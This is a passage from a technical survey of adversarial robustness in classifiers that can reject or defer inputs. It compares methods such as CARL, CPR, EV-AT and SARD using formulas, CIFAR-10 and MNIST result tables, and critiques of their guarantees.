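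$$q = \frac{1}{1+\lambda-2/\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=4$ this is 0.22 instead of 0.20, a small error. At $\lambda=2$ the surrogate never abstains, although it should do so above 1/3.

What Laidlaw and Feizi do prove concerns their baseline, a rule that abstains within a distance $\gamma$ of an ordinary classifier's decision boundary. Give each input its distance to the boundary, with a minus sign if the classifier mislabels it, and let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of these signed distances. Then

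$$R_{\text{nat}} = F(\gamma), \qquad R_{\text{adv}} \le F(\varepsilon-\gamma).$$

An attack can lower the signed distance by at most $\varepsilon$, and an error is accepted only if the signed distance is below $-\gamma$. The theorem does not cover CARL, and the distances are hard to compute for a network.

The table compares the baseline and CARL on CIFAR-10, with a test attack of radius 8/255.

| Method | Clean, mislabelled | Clean, abstained | Accepted error under attack |
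|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, $\gamma=0$ | 22.9% | 0% | 50.9% |
| Baseline, $\gamma=4/255$ | 7.0% | 30.1% | 29.2% |
| Baseline, $\gamma=8/255$ | 2.6% | 47.7% | 11.7% |
| CARL, sum form, $\lambda=1$ | 1.8% | 30.0% | 35.8% |
| CARL, sum form, $\lambda=4$ | 0.4% | 45.3% | 13.9% |
| CARL, product form, $\lambda=1$ | 0.8% | 46.5% | 12.1% |

At similar abstention rates, CARL makes far fewer mistakes than the baseline on clean images but is no better under attack. The comparison may be unfair to CARL, since it was tested against six attacks and the baseline against only one. CARL also runs faster, because the baseline has to run an attack on every input to estimate that input's distance to the boundary.

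The assessment would change if forced rejections also incurred a loss. At a fixed rejection cost of $c=0.2$, the adversarial risk is at least 0.8 times the accepted error plus 0.2 times the share of clean images mislabelled or abstained on. By this measure, seven of the eight CARL classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 do worse than rejecting everything, which has a risk of 0.2. The exception is the product form with $\lambda=1$, whose lower bound is 0.19. Laidlaw and Feizi did not train for this cost, so the comparison shows only how much the choice of target matters.

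### Why an attack must target both parts

An attack that only tries to change the label may push the image into the rejection region, where the attacker causes at most a rejection. Suppose the true class has a score of 1, a wrong class 2 and the abstain class 3. An attack that looks for any score above that of the true class stops here, satisfied, but the classifier abstains. Laidlaw and Feizi instead maximise

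$$\max_{i\ne y,a} z_i - \max\{z_y, z_a\},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. This is −1 in the example and becomes positive exactly when the classifier accepts a wrong label.

An attack can fail even with a suitable objective. When Laidlaw and Feizi maximised their training surrogates directly, training often failed to converge because the gradients were uninformative. Large steps could also jump over a narrow gap between the true class and the abstain class. They therefore varied the objective and used smaller steps. For CARL with the sum form and $\lambda=1$, the best single attack found accepted errors on 30.1% of images, while all six attacks together found them on 35.8%.

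ATRO's training attack takes the rejector into account, because the maximum hinge loss rises with $r(x')-yf(x')$. But Kato and colleagues describe their test attack only as aiming for a wrong class. If the test attack ignored the rejector, their reported errors are too low.

### Rejecting when nearby predictions disagree

Chen and colleagues measure performance with the total robust loss, in which the cost of a rejection depends on the size of the perturbation. Their defence, CPR, is not trained for any particular cost, however. They take a network trained by a standard adversarial method and add a check when it is used:

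1. The network predicts a class for the input.
2. Projected gradient descent searches a small neighbourhood for a point where that class is less likely.
3. If the predicted class at that point is different, the system rejects the input. Otherwise it returns the original prediction.

On CIFAR-10 the search uses 10 steps within a radius of 0.0055, about 1.4/255. Chen and colleagues chose this radius so that the system would reject about 5% of the clean images that the network labels correctly. Each prediction needs 10 extra forward and backward passes through the network.

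The theory concerns an ideal check that finds every disagreement. Suppose it rejects all inputs within $\delta\varepsilon$ of the base classifier's decision boundary. Count an image as an error if the attacker can get a wrong label accepted within $\varepsilon$, or force a rejection within $\alpha\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues prove that the share of errors is at most the base classifier's ordinary robust error at radius

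$$\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\varepsilon\}.$$

They state this for two classes, but the proof works for any number. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$, the chosen radius gives $\delta=0.175$, so for $\alpha$ up to 0.65 the ideal check would reduce the problem to resisting attacks of size 6.6/255. The guarantee does not extend to CPR itself, because CPR's search can miss a nearby disagreement and accept an input that the ideal check would reject.

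Chen and colleagues test their own defence with two kinds of attack. The inner attack looks for a small perturbation that causes a rejection, for example by making the network less confident. The outer attack looks for an accepted error anywhere within $\varepsilon$. It raises the probability of the same wrong class both at the perturbed image and at the point that CPR's search reaches from there. Since that search has no simple derivative, the attack uses an approximate gradient. They count an image as an error if any attack in a large collection succeeds.

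These attacks found errors that others missed. On SVHN, an adversarially trained network with CPR had 64.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on classifiers, but 56.7% under the best outer attack. The choice of inner attack mattered even more on MNIST, where accuracy was 65.8% under one inner attack and 12.3% under another when every forced rejection within $\varepsilon$ counted as an error.

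The table gives the total robust loss for a training method called TRADES, combined with either CPR or a rule that rejects low-confidence predictions. The step cost here applies only when the model rejects the unperturbed image. Neither model was trained on perturbations at the larger radius in each pair.

| Data and attack radius | Low-confidence rule, step cost | CPR, step cost | Low-confidence rule, ramp with $t=2$ | CPR, ramp with $t=2$ |
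|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.133 | 1.000 | 0.208 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0.438 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.849 | 0.781 | 0.849 | 0.787 |

CPR's large advantage on MNIST at 0.4 comes from rejecting large perturbations that the low-confidence rule accepts. At 0.3, the ramp penalises such rejections enough to make CPR worse than the low-confidence rule. The CIFAR-10 gains are consistent but modest. Chen and colleagues computed these losses from single training runs, using 1,000 test images, so the results do not show how much the losses vary between runs.

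### Keeping uncertainty reliable under attack

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared adversarial training methods under common architectures and data augmentations. They found that several methods raised accuracy under attack but worsened the ranking of inputs by uncertainty. Such a network makes fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may pass the rejection threshold.

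EV-AT outputs a number $\alpha_k\ge1$ for each class $k$. The class probabilities are $\alpha_k/\sum_j\alpha_j$, and the system rejects an input when their entropy is above a threshold. During training, the attack perturbs each image to change the values $\log\alpha_k$ as much as possible, and the loss penalises both this change and errors on clean images.

Sournac and colleagues prove that if no $\log\alpha_k$ changes by more than $\omega$, no class probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\omega}$. With $\omega=0.1$, a probability of 0.6 stays above 0.49. The lemma does not bound $\omega$. Training is meant to keep it small, but only for the perturbations that projected gradient descent finds. No calibration result connects the loss to a rejection cost.

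In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, EV-AT gave a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier methods, averaged over clean images and images perturbed by AutoAttack. AutoAttack is designed to change the predicted label, not to make the model certain of the wrong label, so an attack that did both could reduce EV-AT's advantage.

### Learning to defer under attack

Montreuil and colleagues also propose a defence, SARD, against their attacks on the rejector that assigns queries to agents. For each agent $j$, the loss multiplies the total cost of the other agents by a surrogate for failing to choose $j$:

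$$\Phi\Bigl(\frac rs, x, j\Bigr) + \nu\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\bigl\|\Delta_j(x')-\Delta_j(x)\bigr\|_2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ is an ordinary multi-class loss such as cross-entropy, $s$ is a scale, and $\Delta_j$ lists the differences between the rejector's score for agent $j$ and its scores for the other agents. The term weighted by $\nu$ penalises changes in these differences under attack. The loss is convex in the rejector's scores, but not in the weights of a network that produces them.

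Their consistency theorem concerns a different, non-convex loss based on a clipped margin. It bounds the excess deferral loss by a constant times the excess surrogate loss, plus terms for the main model and for restricted function classes. The margin has the wrong sign in the printed version, so a rejector that strongly favours the wrong agent would have zero loss.

The constant also appears to be inverted. For the logarithmic version, Montreuil and colleagues give it as $\log 2$. Suppose one agent is always right, the other is always wrong, and the rejector confidently chooses the wrong one. With the sign corrected, the surrogate is $\log 2$, or 0.69, and its minimum is 0. The excess deferral loss is 1, but the printed bound caps it at $0.69\times0.69=0.48$. Using the reciprocal, $1/\log 2$, makes the bound exactly 1.

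A corollary extends the bound to the convex loss that SARD minimises, but it compares that loss with the minimum of the non-convex one, so the difference need not approach zero. In an example with two agents, exactly one is right, the first with probability 0.6, and the inputs are too far apart for an attack to confuse them. The smallest possible convex loss is 0.673 and the smallest non-convex loss is 0.277. The corollary then guarantees only that a perfect minimiser of the convex loss has an excess of at most $0.396/\log2=0.57$, but even the worst choice of agent has an excess of just 0.2. The corollary therefore does not prove consistency for the loss used in training.

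The measured improvements are nonetheless large.

| Task and measure | Method | Clean | Untargeted attack | Attack steering queries to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | Earlier method | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| California house prices, error | Earlier method | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| California house prices, error | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
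| Pascal VOC object detection, precision | Earlier method | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| Pascal VOC object detection, precision | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.7 |

For CIFAR-100 and house prices, the last column shows an attack that sends queries to a deliberately weak expert. The CIFAR-100 experts were simulated and answered correctly 94% of the time on their assigned categories. The attacks perturbed only the rejector's input. If the model and the rejector shared the same camera image, the system would face a stronger attack, but these experiments did not test that case.
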